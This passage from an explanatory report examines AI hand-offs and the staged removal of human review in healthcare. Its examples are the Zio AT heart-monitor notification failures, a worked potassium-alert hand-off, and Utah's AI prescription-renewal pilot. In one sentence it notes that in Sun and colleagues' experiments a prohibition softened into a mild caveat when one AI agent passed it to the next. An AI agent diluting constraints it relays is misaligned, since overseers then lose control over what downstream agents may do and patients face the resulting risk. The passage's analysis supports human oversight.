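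Backup routes depend even more on failures being independent. If a call to the patient and a call to a relative each succeed 85% of the time, and their failures are unrelated, at least one should succeed about 98% of the time. If calls fail mainly because the clinic's phone line is down, the second number adds almost nothing. A backup is most useful when it avoids whatever usually breaks the main route, so a patch that can sound an alarm on the patient's wrist or phone may be more useful than another call from the same clinic.

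## How to specify and test a hand-off

The Zio AT, a heart monitor made by iRhythm Technologies and sold in the United States, failed some patients at the hand-off between two steps that both worked. It is a patch much like the one in the heart example, and it records the heartbeat for up to 14 days. A wireless device the patient carries sends suspicious episodes to the company. Technicians there notify the patient's doctor if an episode meets criteria the doctor has chosen.

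### The Zio AT warning letter

The monitor could send only 100 episodes that the patient marked with a button and 500 that the software detected. Once it reached either limit, it kept recording but sent no more episodes of that kind. After an inspection of the company, FDA (2022) listed 28 complaints since June 2019 about episodes that warranted a call to the doctor but were not reported while the patient wore the patch. Two of these patients died. The doctor of one had asked to hear about such rhythms immediately but learned of them eight days after the death. Another patient had ventricular tachycardia for 32 minutes and lost consciousness, and the report came a week later.

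A prompt call might not have saved the patients who died, because some of these rhythms kill within minutes. But the episodes did appear in the final reports the company produced after patients had worn the patch, so the information was lost between recording and notification, and better detection would not have helped.

Data from some other patients reached the company but went no further because the patients' registration was incomplete. FDA inspectors reviewed 39 such cases and found reports held up by missing billing or insurance details. A doctor doesn't need insurance details to act on a dangerous heart rhythm.

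FDA's warning letter *iRhythm Technologies, Inc* (2023) explains the agency's reasoning. The FDA had cleared the monitor for patients who did not need real-time monitoring, because the reports were too slow for life-threatening rhythms. The company then advertised "near real-time monitoring" for "high-risk patients". The FDA considered these a new group of patients, which required a new clearance. It also objected that the instructions did not tell doctors about the monitor's transmission limit or what to do when a patient reached it. Patients got no notice when the equipment stopped sending. It stayed dark and quiet, which their manual described as normal operation.

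iRhythm replied that the limit was part of the design and not a fault. It said that it notified doctors as a patient approached the limit and offered a replacement patch. If it couldn't reach the doctor, it proposed to send a new patch straight to the patient. The FDA found both answers inadequate, since doctors need to know about the limit beforehand and the patient would not know what to do with the second patch. The company also went back through 999,328 complaints, which led it to file 13 reports of possible harm or malfunction. It updated the labelling on both the limit and the registration delays, in what the FDA classed as a Class II recall, the middle of its three levels of seriousness.

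The FDA cleared changes to the monitor's design in October 2024 (Philpott, 2024, *iRhythm secures 510(k) clearance for Zio device updates after FDA warning*). A second clearance, which MedTech Dive reported a week later, covered further design changes and new labelling. On 30 April 2026 iRhythm was still under the warning letter, although its chief executive said an outside review of its quality system had found nothing material (MarketBeat, 2026, *iRhythm Technologies Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*). The Zio AT remains on sale, and iRhythm has postponed its application for a successor until 2027 (Lincoln, 2026, *What iRhythm Technologies (IRTC) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*).

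### What a hand-off should contain

Doctors who prescribed the Zio AT could specify which rhythms they wanted to hear about and how soon. The instructions did not cover what would happen if the messages stopped. A sound hand-off needs to cover both, in seven parts:

- **The finding and its evidence**, so that the recipient can disagree with it.
- **The uncertainty**, including what nobody has checked.
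- **What has already happened**, so that nobody repeats a step or wrongly assumes that someone else took it.
- **The request**, stated as an action.
- **The authority that passes with it**, including what the recipient and the software may not do.
- **The time limit** for accepting the case and for acting on it.
- **The fallback** if nobody answers.

Suppose a routine blood test shows that the woman with diabetes has very high potassium, which can stop the heart. An AI agent at the laboratory picks up the result at 18:10, after her doctor has gone home, and sends this hand-off to the doctor on call. The details are invented, and a real hospital would need to set its own times.

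| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding and evidence | Potassium is 6.9 mmol/L in this afternoon's sample. It was 4.8 in March. Both results are attached. |
| Uncertainty | Damaged blood cells can cause a false high reading, but the laboratory found no sign of damage. Nobody has asked her about symptoms. |
| Already done | The laboratory measured the same sample again and got 6.8. Her record lists two drugs that can raise potassium. Nobody has contacted her. |
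| Request | Phone her now and decide whether she needs emergency assessment tonight. |
| Authority | Dr Mensah decides on treatment and transport. The agent may send her record to the emergency department. It must not change her medicines or tell her that she can wait. Until Dr Mensah accepts the case, Mr Reyes, the laboratory's duty scientist, is responsible for it. |
| Time limit | Accept by 18:20. Speak to the patient by 18:40. |
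| If nobody answers | At 18:20, phone Dr Larsen, who is second on call. At 18:30, Ms Okafor, the duty nurse, phones the patient and sends her to the emergency department under a standing instruction. If the patient doesn't answer, Ms Okafor asks the ambulance service to check on her. |

The sentence about Mr Reyes covers the ten minutes when the agent has sent the message and nobody has accepted it. Without him, the laboratory might think the case belongs to Dr Mensah while Dr Mensah is driving and hasn't seen it. Software can keep trying to reach people during those minutes, but it can't be held responsible for the result, so the sending side needs a named person too.

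The wording about medicines is blunt to keep the prohibition from becoming a mild caveat when it is passed to the next agent, as happened in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

### Evidence from hand-offs between people

Hospitals already use similar lists when doctors change shifts. The best known is I-PASS, which stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency planning, and synthesis by the receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor repeats back the main points.

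*Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2014) tested I-PASS with trainee doctors on children's wards at nine North American hospitals, comparing errors before and after its introduction across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable harm fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Unpreventable harm hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the improvement came from the later patients being healthier. The hand-offs took no longer than before.

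The study had no control group over the same period, so other improvements may have contributed to the fall in errors. Three of the nine hospitals had no significant reduction. The doctors also received training, feedback from senior colleagues and a campaign to change habits, so the results don't show how much of the fall was due to the list. A hospital that only adds I-PASS headings to an agent's messages is copying the easiest part of the programme and leaving out the training, feedback and campaign.

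Repeating back is the part of I-PASS that transfers worst to AI. A doctor who restates the plan in their own words and hesitates over part of it reveals something about what they have understood. A language model can write a flawless summary of the plan and then act against it, so it is safer to test what the receiving program does next. I-PASS also depends on two doctors having set aside time to talk about their patients. A potassium alert reaches someone who is busy with other work and may have no way to ask the sender a question.

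### Approve first, or act unless stopped

A hand-off that requests an action has to specify whether the software waits for approval or acts unless someone objects in time. This default applies only when nobody answers, which happens often enough to matter.

Suppose software flags 100 possible emergencies, and 30 of the patients need an ambulance. A clinician reviews 90% of the cases in time and judges them all correctly. The other 10% go unanswered, and 30% of them are also real emergencies.

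| Default | Real emergencies with no ambulance | Unnecessary ambulances |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for approval | 3 | 0 |
| Act unless stopped | 0 | 7 |

The clinician is equally careful in both rows. Acting unless stopped is better here if one missed emergency does more harm than about 2.3 unnecessary ambulances (7 ÷ 3), which it almost certainly does unless ambulances are very scarce. If only 1 patient in 100 needed an ambulance, the threshold would be 99 unnecessary ambulances, and waiting for approval might be better.

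The same reasoning gives a rough guide for other actions:

| | Easy to undo | Hard to undo |
|---|---|---|
| **Days to spare** | Act unless stopped, as with booking a repeat blood test | Approve first, as with cancelling an operation |
| **Minutes to spare** | Act at once and tell someone, as with calling a nurse to the bedside | Agree on a rule in advance for cases when nobody answers |

The last box is the difficult one. If there is time, a clinician should decide, but the hospital can't leave the outcome to whoever happens to be near a screen. In the potassium example, doctors with the right authority made the decision on a quiet day by writing the standing instruction, which the nurse carries out at 18:30.

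### Who receives it, and what if nobody replies

Sending a case to a named person makes it clear who should act, but that person may be asleep, in surgery or on holiday. A shared queue avoids this problem because anyone who is free can take the next case, but everyone can assume that someone else will take the difficult ones. A queue suits work that can wait several hours, provided that one person checks it at a fixed time and takes responsibility for any remaining cases.

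Urgent cases need a named recipient and a named backup. The software should take both names from the duty roster when it sends the case, because a fixed list will eventually include people who have left.

When there is no reply, the sender can wait, repeat the message or use a fallback. Waiting is reasonable only if the delay is harmless. Repeating helps if the message probably didn't arrive, and works better by another route, such as a phone call after an unanswered text. But a third text to a doctor in surgery only causes delay, so the fallback should start at a set time, even if there are repeats left.

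A fallback also has to make sense to the person it reaches. iRhythm's proposal to post a second patch was a kind of fallback, but a patient who received the patch without an explanation might not have used it.

### How a confirmation request works

When an agent pauses for confirmation, it should show the person the exact action, the evidence for it, the consequences of waiting and the reason it stopped. If it stopped because its confidence was too low, the doctor needs to examine the evidence. If it stopped because the action exceeds its authority, the evidence may be clear, but the doctor still has to judge whether the action is right for this patient.

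The doctor can approve the action, refuse it, change it or let the request expire. An approval should cover only that action and last only a limited time. If a doctor approves a dose at noon and a worrying kidney result arrives at two o'clock, the agent has to ask again.

An agent can let more errors through if it asks a doctor to approve too many of its actions. Suppose it takes 100 actions a day and 4 of them are wrong. If it asks about all 100, the doctor gets tired and notices only half of the errors, so 2 get through. If it asks about only the 20 riskiest actions, which include 3 of the errors, the doctor is less tired and might notice 90% of those 3. An average of 1.3 errors a day would then get through, including the one the doctor wasn't asked about.

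| Requests per day | Errors among them | Share noticed | Errors stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 50% | 2.0 |
| 20 | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |

These figures are invented, and the advantage disappears if the doctor catches more than about two-thirds of errors when reviewing everything. It also depends on how well the agent identifies risky actions. One error a day is now among the 80 actions nobody sees, so someone has to audit a sample of those.

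Requests also take time from other work. One theme in the interviews by Mache and colleagues was that meaningful human control requires the right organisational conditions. Enough time is one such condition. At a minute each, 100 requests a day take an hour and 40 minutes, and people are likely to skim them if the hospital doesn't free that time.

A hospital can reduce the number of requests without giving up control of important decisions. Doctors can approve a class of small changes in advance, within limits, as in the insulin rule described earlier. The agent can send non-urgent requests together and stop asking questions whose answers wouldn't change what it does.

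A high approval rate is hard to interpret. If doctors approve 998 of an agent's 1,000 requests, the agent may be excellent or the doctors may have stopped reading them. The hospital can find out by including a few requests with deliberate errors and counting how many the doctors refuse. A block prevents these actions from taking effect even if a doctor approves them.

### Linked assistants in record systems

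Hand-offs between programs are likely to become common inside the record systems that hospitals already use. In August 2025 Epic, the record-system company whose sepsis model did poorly in Michigan, announced three assistants: Emmie for patients, Art for clinicians and Penny for billing and administration. Having all three in one system makes it easy to pass information between them, but also easy to overlook that each recipient needs it for a different purpose.

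Suppose a patient tells a patient-facing assistant that she has stopped taking her blood-pressure tablets because they make her dizzy. A clinician-facing assistant includes this in the summary for her next visit. An administrative assistant then uses the record to support a request to her insurer for a more expensive drug. Her remark has become evidence that a treatment failed, although no clinician has asked how long she took the tablets or whether something else made her dizzy.

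The hospital could prevent this with three rules. The patient checks the wording before the first assistant sends it. The remark stays labelled as her own report until a clinician confirms it. The administrative assistant may use only confirmed entries, and a staff member approves the request before it goes to the insurer. If the dizziness is severe, it shouldn't wait for the visit, so the first assistant also needs a way to reach a nurse urgently.

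The clinician may also want to ask where an entry came from. Chen (2024), in *Digital Information Ecosystems in Modern Care Coordination and Patient Care Pathways*, notes that record systems often lack tools for staff to discuss a particular patient's information directly. If the assistants can exchange messages about a patient and the staff can't, a doubtful entry may reach clinicians who never learn that anyone doubted it.

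### Tests before and after launch

Testing each part separately would probably have missed the Zio AT's main problem, because the patch recorded, the software detected arrhythmias, and the technicians could make phone calls. To find this kind of failure, a hospital has to enter a made-up case at the start of the process and check whether someone calls a test phone at the end.

The injected test cases should include conditions that rarely occur in a short trial. For a monitor with the Zio AT's limits, the most informative case would be a patient whose 501st automatically detected episode is ventricular tachycardia. A test with ten episodes would pass every time because it would never reach the limit. The hospital should run some cases at night and at weekends, when staffing is different. Staff need to know that drills take place, and no drill should be able to send a real ambulance or change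 a real patient's treatment.

In one hand-off test, neither the first nor the second doctor on the list answers. The test passes only if the fallback starts at the specified minute. Equipment can also lose contact. iRhythm's system automatically created a ticket when a patient's wireless device had been out of contact for 4 or 24 hours, but FDA found that the company didn't review these tickets as possible complaints. A useful test is to switch the device off and see who contacts the patient.

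Testers can check how the hand-off handles missing data by removing one item at a time, such as the insurance number, the patient's phone number or the list of medicines. The clinical message should still go out, with the gap clearly marked. If the phone number is missing, the system should prompt for it when the patient receives the monitor, before any emergency.

Testers should check what happens when two agents disagree, for example when one reads a trace as ventricular tachycardia and the other reads it as the patient brushing their teeth. The system might accept whichever answer came last, or let the agents keep exchanging answers until the deadline passes. It should show the clinician the trace and both readings within the time limit for the more serious one. Testers should also try a disagreement about facts, such as whether anyone has phoned the patient, because the wrong answer could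 end the search for the patient.

If a hospital runs n independent tests of a hand-off without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). After 60 such tests, up to about 5% of hand-offs might still fail, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 failure-free tests. Even 300 tests run on weekday mornings would provide little evidence about how the hand-off works on Sunday nights.

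### Measures in daily use

Once the system is running, a poorly chosen denominator can hide most of its failures. Suppose patients have 40 serious episodes in a month. The system escalates 50 episodes, 36 of them serious, and staff speak to the patient in 30 of those 36.

| Measure | Result | A more flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged within the time limit | 42 of 50 escalations (84%) | Average time to acknowledgement, which leaves out messages that nobody answered |
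| Loops closed, meaning that staff spoke to the patient | 30 of 40 serious episodes (75%) | 30 of 36 (83%), which leaves out episodes that the system never escalated |
| Escalations missed | 4 of 40 serious episodes (10%) | The number of complaints |
| Escalations not needed | 14 of 50 escalations (28%) | 14 as a share of all recordings, most of which were normal |

The last two measures belong together, because a hospital that sets a target only for unnecessary escalations can meet it by missing more of the serious episodes.

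Record systems can supply much of the data. According to Chen, their time-stamped logs show who opened or changed an entry, and analysts can compare these logs with the pathway the hospital planned. But staff don't document everything they do, so someone should check a sample of cases with the people involved. A nurse may have phoned the patient without recording the call, for example.

Missed escalations are the hardest to count because they leave no message to follow up. Finding them requires checking the original recordings for episodes that should have led to a call. iRhythm could have found them without waiting for complaints by comparing each patient's final report, which covered the whole recording, with the notifications that doctors had received.

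## Removing human review in stages

A hospital that gets good results on tests like these will eventually want to stop checking every output, because checking is expensive and software that needs approval for everything can't do much overnight when nobody is free to give it. But a hospital that drops the check all at once will learn how the software behaves alone only after patients depend on it. The usual compromise is to remove review in stages and decide at each stage whether to continue. Utah has been trying this since January 2026 with an AI that renews prescriptions, and has published enough about the pilot to show where the method is weak.

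### Four stages

A typical sequence has four stages:

1. The AI runs silently. It processes real cases, but nobody who treats the patients sees its output.
2. A person approves each output before it takes effect.
3. Each output takes effect at once, and a person checks it afterwards.
4. A person handles only the cases that the AI sends on, and perhaps audits a sample of the rest.

The AI has no authority in the first stage. The second stage is augmentation, and the last two are automation. The biggest change therefore comes between the second and third stages, but it can look like a minor change of schedule because the same doctors read the same cases a day later.

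| Move | Evidence that should permit it | What should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| From silent running to approval of each output | Accuracy on local patients, judged by people who haven't seen the AI's answer | Failures that appear only once staff use the output |
| From approval to checking afterwards | A rate of serious errors below a limit set in advance, found by reviewers of known reliability; errors that someone can still correct a day or two later | More errors than the limit allows, or reviews that run late |
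| From checking everything to handling exceptions | The same over many more cases, plus evidence that the AI sends on the cases it should | Serious errors among the cases it kept |

Events such as a new software version or a new group of patients should send the system back a stage, even if nothing has gone wrong, because the old evidence may no longer apply.

A hospital should calculate its limit on errors. Suppose it will accept 1 serious error per 1,000 cases. Going back a stage at the first error would be too strict, because software that exactly meets this standard has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 1,000 cases. If the hospital instead goes back at the third error in 1,000 cases, it would do so about 8% of the time with software that meets the standard and about 88% of the time with software five times worse. But if an error kills or badly injures someone, the hospital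 should stop the software at once and find out why it happened, whatever the error count.

### How the Utah pilot works

Doctronic, a New York start-up, runs the service under an agreement that waives some of Utah's rules on who may prescribe. Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes each step. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The software compares the photo with records in Surescripts, a national prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor.

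The AI then asks what the drug is for, whether it still works, and whether the patient has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also asks about other medicines and supplements, to look for interactions, and about any blood tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit its guidelines, it renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it must escalate the case to a doctor licensed in Utah. Patients and pharmacists can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists see a label on each renewal from the AI.

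About 190 medicines are eligible, including common drugs for blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. The AI may not renew controlled substances, start a new drug or change a dose. The company also left out all injectable drugs. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

Doctronic skipped silent running and began with a doctor approving each prescription renewal. Its proposal relied on an earlier study, co-written by two of the company's founders, that covered 500 urgent-care video visits. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of those visits, and the treatment plans agreed in 99.2%. This was weak evidence for renewals because diagnosing a new illness differs from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug. The company could have run the AI silently on a few thousand ordinary renewal requests and compared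 its answers with what doctors did.

The agreement sets out three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Review by a doctor | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every renewal decision, before anything goes to the pharmacy | Augmentation |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal decision, afterwards | Automation |
| Three | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | Automation |

Early news reports overstated the software's authority, although declared authority usually understates what software does. Fortune (2026) described an AI prescribing with no doctor required, when a doctor was still approving every renewal.

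The sources disagree about what the 250 refers to. The agreement counts patients across the whole service. Fortune and Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) report 250 for each group of medicines. Nonalgorithmic also reports 250 per group, with the next 1,000 in each group checked afterwards. The difference matters a great deal for risky drugs that few patients take. If blood thinners made up 3% of renewals, 250 patients overall would include about 8 who take them. Eight renewals without a serious error would be compatible with a true rate of serious errors of up to 31%.

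### What 250 clean cases can show

Even if 250 cases in one group produce no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%, or 1 in 83, at 95% confidence, by the 3/n rule used earlier for hand-off tests. With 1,000 cases and no serious errors, the limit falls to about 0.3%. The next table shows how often a run would have no serious errors by chance.

| True rate of serious errors | Chance of none in 250 | Chance of none in 1,000 | Chance of none in 3,000 |
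|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8% | Under 0.01% | Almost zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 78% | 37% | 5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 98% | 90% | 74% |

Reviewers in phase one can detect a bad system, but they can't distinguish a fairly good one from a very good one. If the system made a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 renewals, they would probably see none, yet a service that renewed a million prescriptions a year would make 1,000 such errors.

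This doesn't mean the state should demand millions of cases first. Doctors also make mistakes with renewals, and if they get more than 1 in 1,000 wrong, the AI would be an improvement. Finding out would require putting a few thousand ordinary renewals by doctors through the same review.

The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately to renew a second or third drug (*Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). Three renewals for one person are less informative than three renewals for three people, so it is better to count patients, as the agreement does, than renewals.

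Fierce Healthcare describes phase two differently, reporting that the company checks only 10% of cases. If that is right, the company would review about 100 of 1,000 cases. Finding no errors in those would put the upper limit on the error rate at about 3%, which would be weaker evidence than phase one provided.

Sampling in phase three is even worse at finding rare errors. Suppose the service handles 1,000 renewals a month and one of those each month is seriously wrong. A random 5–10% sample would take an average of 10 to 20 months to include one of these errors, and by then 10 to 20 patients would have received a seriously wrong renewal. The agreement also calls for a quarterly analysis of escalated cases, but a doctor has already seen those. The reviewers would do better to sample renewals for blood thinners and for patients with several illnesses much more heavily than renewals for drugs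 like allergy tablets.

### The 91% and the 97%

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. Some accounts say that doctors agreed with the AI 91% of the time and others say 97%. Both figures come from the state's data sheet, but they measure different things.

TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and that the first doctor to review these agreed in 91% of them. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. Fierce Healthcare reports that a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases and usually agreed with the AI, so at least one of the two doctors thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of cases.

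Per 100 requests, the results work out roughly as follows:

| What the AI did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | First doctor agreed | 65.5 |
| Recommended renewal | First doctor wanted more information, second agreed with the AI | 4.3 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither doctor agreed | 2.2 |
| Escalated the case | Doctor agreed | 19.3 |
| Escalated the case | Doctor thought it overcautious | 8.7 |

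The 91% is the better measure of agreement. For the 97%, second opinions were sought only when the first doctor disagreed with the AI, so they could only raise the agreement rate. If second doctors had also reviewed the cases where the first doctor agreed, and had objected to 5% of them, about three more requests per 100 would have been in dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a blog post that found the results reasonable, gives the 97% correctly but omits the 91%. Nonalgorithmic reports that the company has publicly claimed 97% agreement with human doctors.

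The second doctor disagreed with the first in about two-thirds of the disputed cases, so one doctor's opinion is an unreliable standard for judging the AI. A doctor may also disagree only because they want a blood test first, which doesn't mean the AI made a dangerous mistake. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the state's page on the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents at about three months and said the disagreements so far ranged from no risk to "minor-to-moderate" risk. Outside testers who deliberately attacked the system found possible vulnerabilities, though the state thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

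Doctors thought 31% of the escalations were overcautious, and Adam Oskowitz, the other co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. That might be sensible, since every needless escalation delays someone's medicine. But the 91% figure comes from the cautious version. A looser version would approve cases that nobody has yet seen the system approve, so a doctor should go back to reviewing those cases first.

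### The figures to September

Later figures make the service look much less automatic. From January to September 2026 it received 2,317 requests, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. Nonalgorithmic takes these numbers from Doctronic's reports to the state, which the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the public radio station KUER published on 22 October.

The AI renewed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests, or under 26%, far below the 72% in the May results. The 72% may cover only requests that reached a decision, while the 2,317 may include requests from people who gave up, failed the identity check or asked for a drug that isn't on the list. Whatever the explanation, the low share of renewals limits how much time the service saves doctors and how many patients it helps.

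In 13 of the renewals that doctors reviewed, both reviewers disagreed with the AI and flagged a safety concern. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 completed renewals, the rate was at least 2.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 4%. These renewals did not necessarily harm anyone, because a doctor could stop them in phase one. In phase three, most such renewals would go straight to the pharmacy.

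The small numbers also affect the timetable. The drug list has about nine classes of medicine. If those are the groups that each need 250 reviewed renewals, the total is 2,250, and at fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, phase one would last almost three years. The agreement runs for 12 months and allows one extension of up to 12 more, so the state would have to leave the less common drugs in phase one or require fewer cases. Leaving them there is better, since the drugs don't all have to advance at the same time.

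### The medical board and the state

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April to suspend the programme immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. The signatories complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. They also argued that a refill is a clinical decision that requires someone to adjust doses, look for side effects and interactions, and make sure the drug still works. A patient who keeps refilling without this review could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

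The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says that medical specialists had reviewed the plan before launch and that the AI asks about the things the board listed. The state's reason for not suspending was that a doctor was reviewing every decision in phase one. It also reminded the board that its role is advisory, and invited it to look at the data and comment on future proposals.

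The state had the better argument about suspension, since a doctor who must approve each renewal can stop a bad one. But in its reply, the state said little about whether phase two would be safe, which was the board's main worry. The state was also late in promising to consult the board, which includes doctors, a pharmacist and physician assistants. Their advice would have been most useful before anyone settled the drug list. The state has since set up a joint working group with the board.

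Other doctors worry that patients will miss check-ups when renewals are automated. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) points out that doctors use an expiring prescription to get patients in for a check-up. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Doctronic's AI for prescription renewals gets OK from Utah, stirs some debate* (2026) reports that the service doesn't alert patients' primary care doctors to renewals. A doctor may therefore not know that a patient has stopped coming in, and may miss a gradual rise in blood pressure that a check-up would have shown.

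This objection is stronger for patients with a regular doctor, for whom a renewal in minutes may replace a useful visit, than for patients with no doctor, who might otherwise run out of tablets. The state promised in its launch announcement to track adherence, satisfaction, safety and cost, but at about three months it had no robust evidence of benefits because it had scheduled most of those measurements for later phases.

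### Should the AI see the patient's record?

If the woman with diabetes used the service to renew metformin, a common diabetes drug, its safety for her would depend on how well her kidneys worked, which she may not know. Nonalgorithmic quotes an article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* that says "Rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see" and notes that no public information shows the system can see laboratory results or doctors' notes.

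The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) took up this problem in a memorandum of 6 May. It considered three options:

- **Option A** would allow an AI renewal only if the service could retrieve the patient's health record or the patient accepted a free video appointment.
- **Option B** would require the service to recommend one of these and to record why a patient declined.
- **Option C** would change nothing.

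The memorandum recommends Option B, arguing mainly that ordinary renewals often happen without the full record too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests with little individual review, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of a drug on file without asking the prescriber. Option A could also shut out people with no regular doctor, an estimated 22% of adults in Utah.

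The comparison is fair, though the memorandum acknowledges that a pharmacist talks to the patient face to face and that past results matter most in long-term illness. Two of its other arguments are much weaker. It says that the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin, which the memorandum itself gives as an example of a drug for which kidney results matter, and levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that doctors normally adjust by blood test. It also counts doctors' review in phase one as a reason not to require the record. That review is temporary, so the state should decide about records as if it had already ended.

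The memorandum proposes tighter rules for some drugs, which in effect give the AI less authority over them:

| Drug | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heart rhythms | Remove it from the list, along with similar drugs |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, recent or planned procedures and interacting drugs, and escalate after any "yes"; 30 days' supply at first; a doctor's visit at about day 90, then twice a year; current laboratory results on file |
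| Prednisone and similar steroids | No automatic renewal of short courses; for long-term prednisone, a doctor's visit at day 60, then every three months |
| Chlorthalidone, for blood pressure | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90 |

This approach is better than a single rule for every drug because the requirements depend on the harm that missing information could cause. For apixaban, it is close to Option A.

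The memorandum also covers who pays if the AI makes an error. Doctronic's terms of service excluded liability for malpractice, denied that use of the service created a doctor–patient relationship, and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The state wanted the malpractice clause removed and the other two clauses not to apply to renewals. According to Nonalgorithmic, the August article in *JAMA Internal Medicine* still described terms that denied the relationship, capped damages and required individual arbitration.

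### Where the pilot stands

The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after launch, according to Fierce Healthcare. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon. Stanford Law School had criticised the pilot in March for not planning an independent evaluation. The state has since started one, which 10 volunteer clinicians are carrying out, according to a November report by Nonalgorithmic.

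Utah widened the experiment in October with pilots that include acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, as Stevens (2026) reports in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The acne pilot lets an AI issue a first prescription, which Doctronic's agreement forbids, but KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026) reports that a doctor must review every case. Michelle Mello of Stanford, quoted by TechTarget, had warned of "scope creep", in which a product gains new powers with less scrutiny than it faced at first. Requiring full review of first prescriptions is the right protection against this, as long as good results on renewals aren't used to shorten that review.

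### Does the reviewer catch errors?

Several experiments suggest that people miss many errors when the AI has already given a wrong answer, yet the approach described above assumes that a doctor's review reliably finds them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time, the moderately experienced 25% and the most experienced 46%.

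Showing doctors how an AI reached its answer may not help them much in catching its mistakes. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), 457 American hospital clinicians assessed written cases of breathing failure. On their own, they were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Adding images that highlighted what the AI had relied on did not significantly reduce the harm. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, even though the images pointed to irrelevant features.

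Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI. Half received advice from a language model with deliberate errors in three of six cases, and the others received advice without errors. The doctors who were shown errors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others.

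Nobody's health was at stake in these experiments, and a doctor may be more careful with a real patient. But wrong answers were common, appearing in a third to a half of cases in two of the three experiments. A reviewer who has approved 500 good renewals in a row has much less reason to expect the next one to be bad.

Suppose an AI makes a serious error in 1% of renewals, and the reviewer catches 60% of these. Of 10,000 renewals, 100 have a serious error. The reviewer stops 60 of them, and 40 reach patients. Review reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.4%, which is useful but far from complete protection.

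A reviewer who catches only 60% of errors makes the AI look more accurate than it is. If the AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 renewals, the log shows an error rate of 0.6% instead of 1%, because the 40 missed errors look like agreement. Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a period in which reviewers find no errors. If reviewers catch 60% of serious errors and find none in 250 cases, the upper limit on the true rate is about 2%, rather than the 1.2% it would be if they caught every one. For 1,000 cases, the limit is 0.5% rather than 0.3%.

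A review that catches more errors provides better evidence about the AI, but removing it also lets more errors reach patients. If the AI errs in 1% of cases, removing a reviewer who catches 90% of those errors would raise the rate of errors reaching patients from 0.1% to 1%, while removing one who catches 20% would raise it only from 0.8% to 1%. A hospital may therefore be right to end a review that catches few errors, but it can't then cite the low number of errors found as proof that the AI is safe.

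The hospital can measure the catch rate with planted errors, as suggested earlier for confirmation requests. It can also have some doctors decide before they see the AI's recommendation. In Utah, the doctors whose reviews produced the five-month results worked with Doctronic and judged each case from information the AI had gathered. If the AI never asked about black stools, a sign of bleeding, a doctor reviewing a blood-thinner renewal might not think of it either. A doctor could phone a random sample of patients and take their histories from scratch, which would be slow but would reveal what the AI fails to ask.

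### When people lose the skill

Every plan to reverse a stage assumes that people can resume the work. A Polish study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, raised doubts about this.

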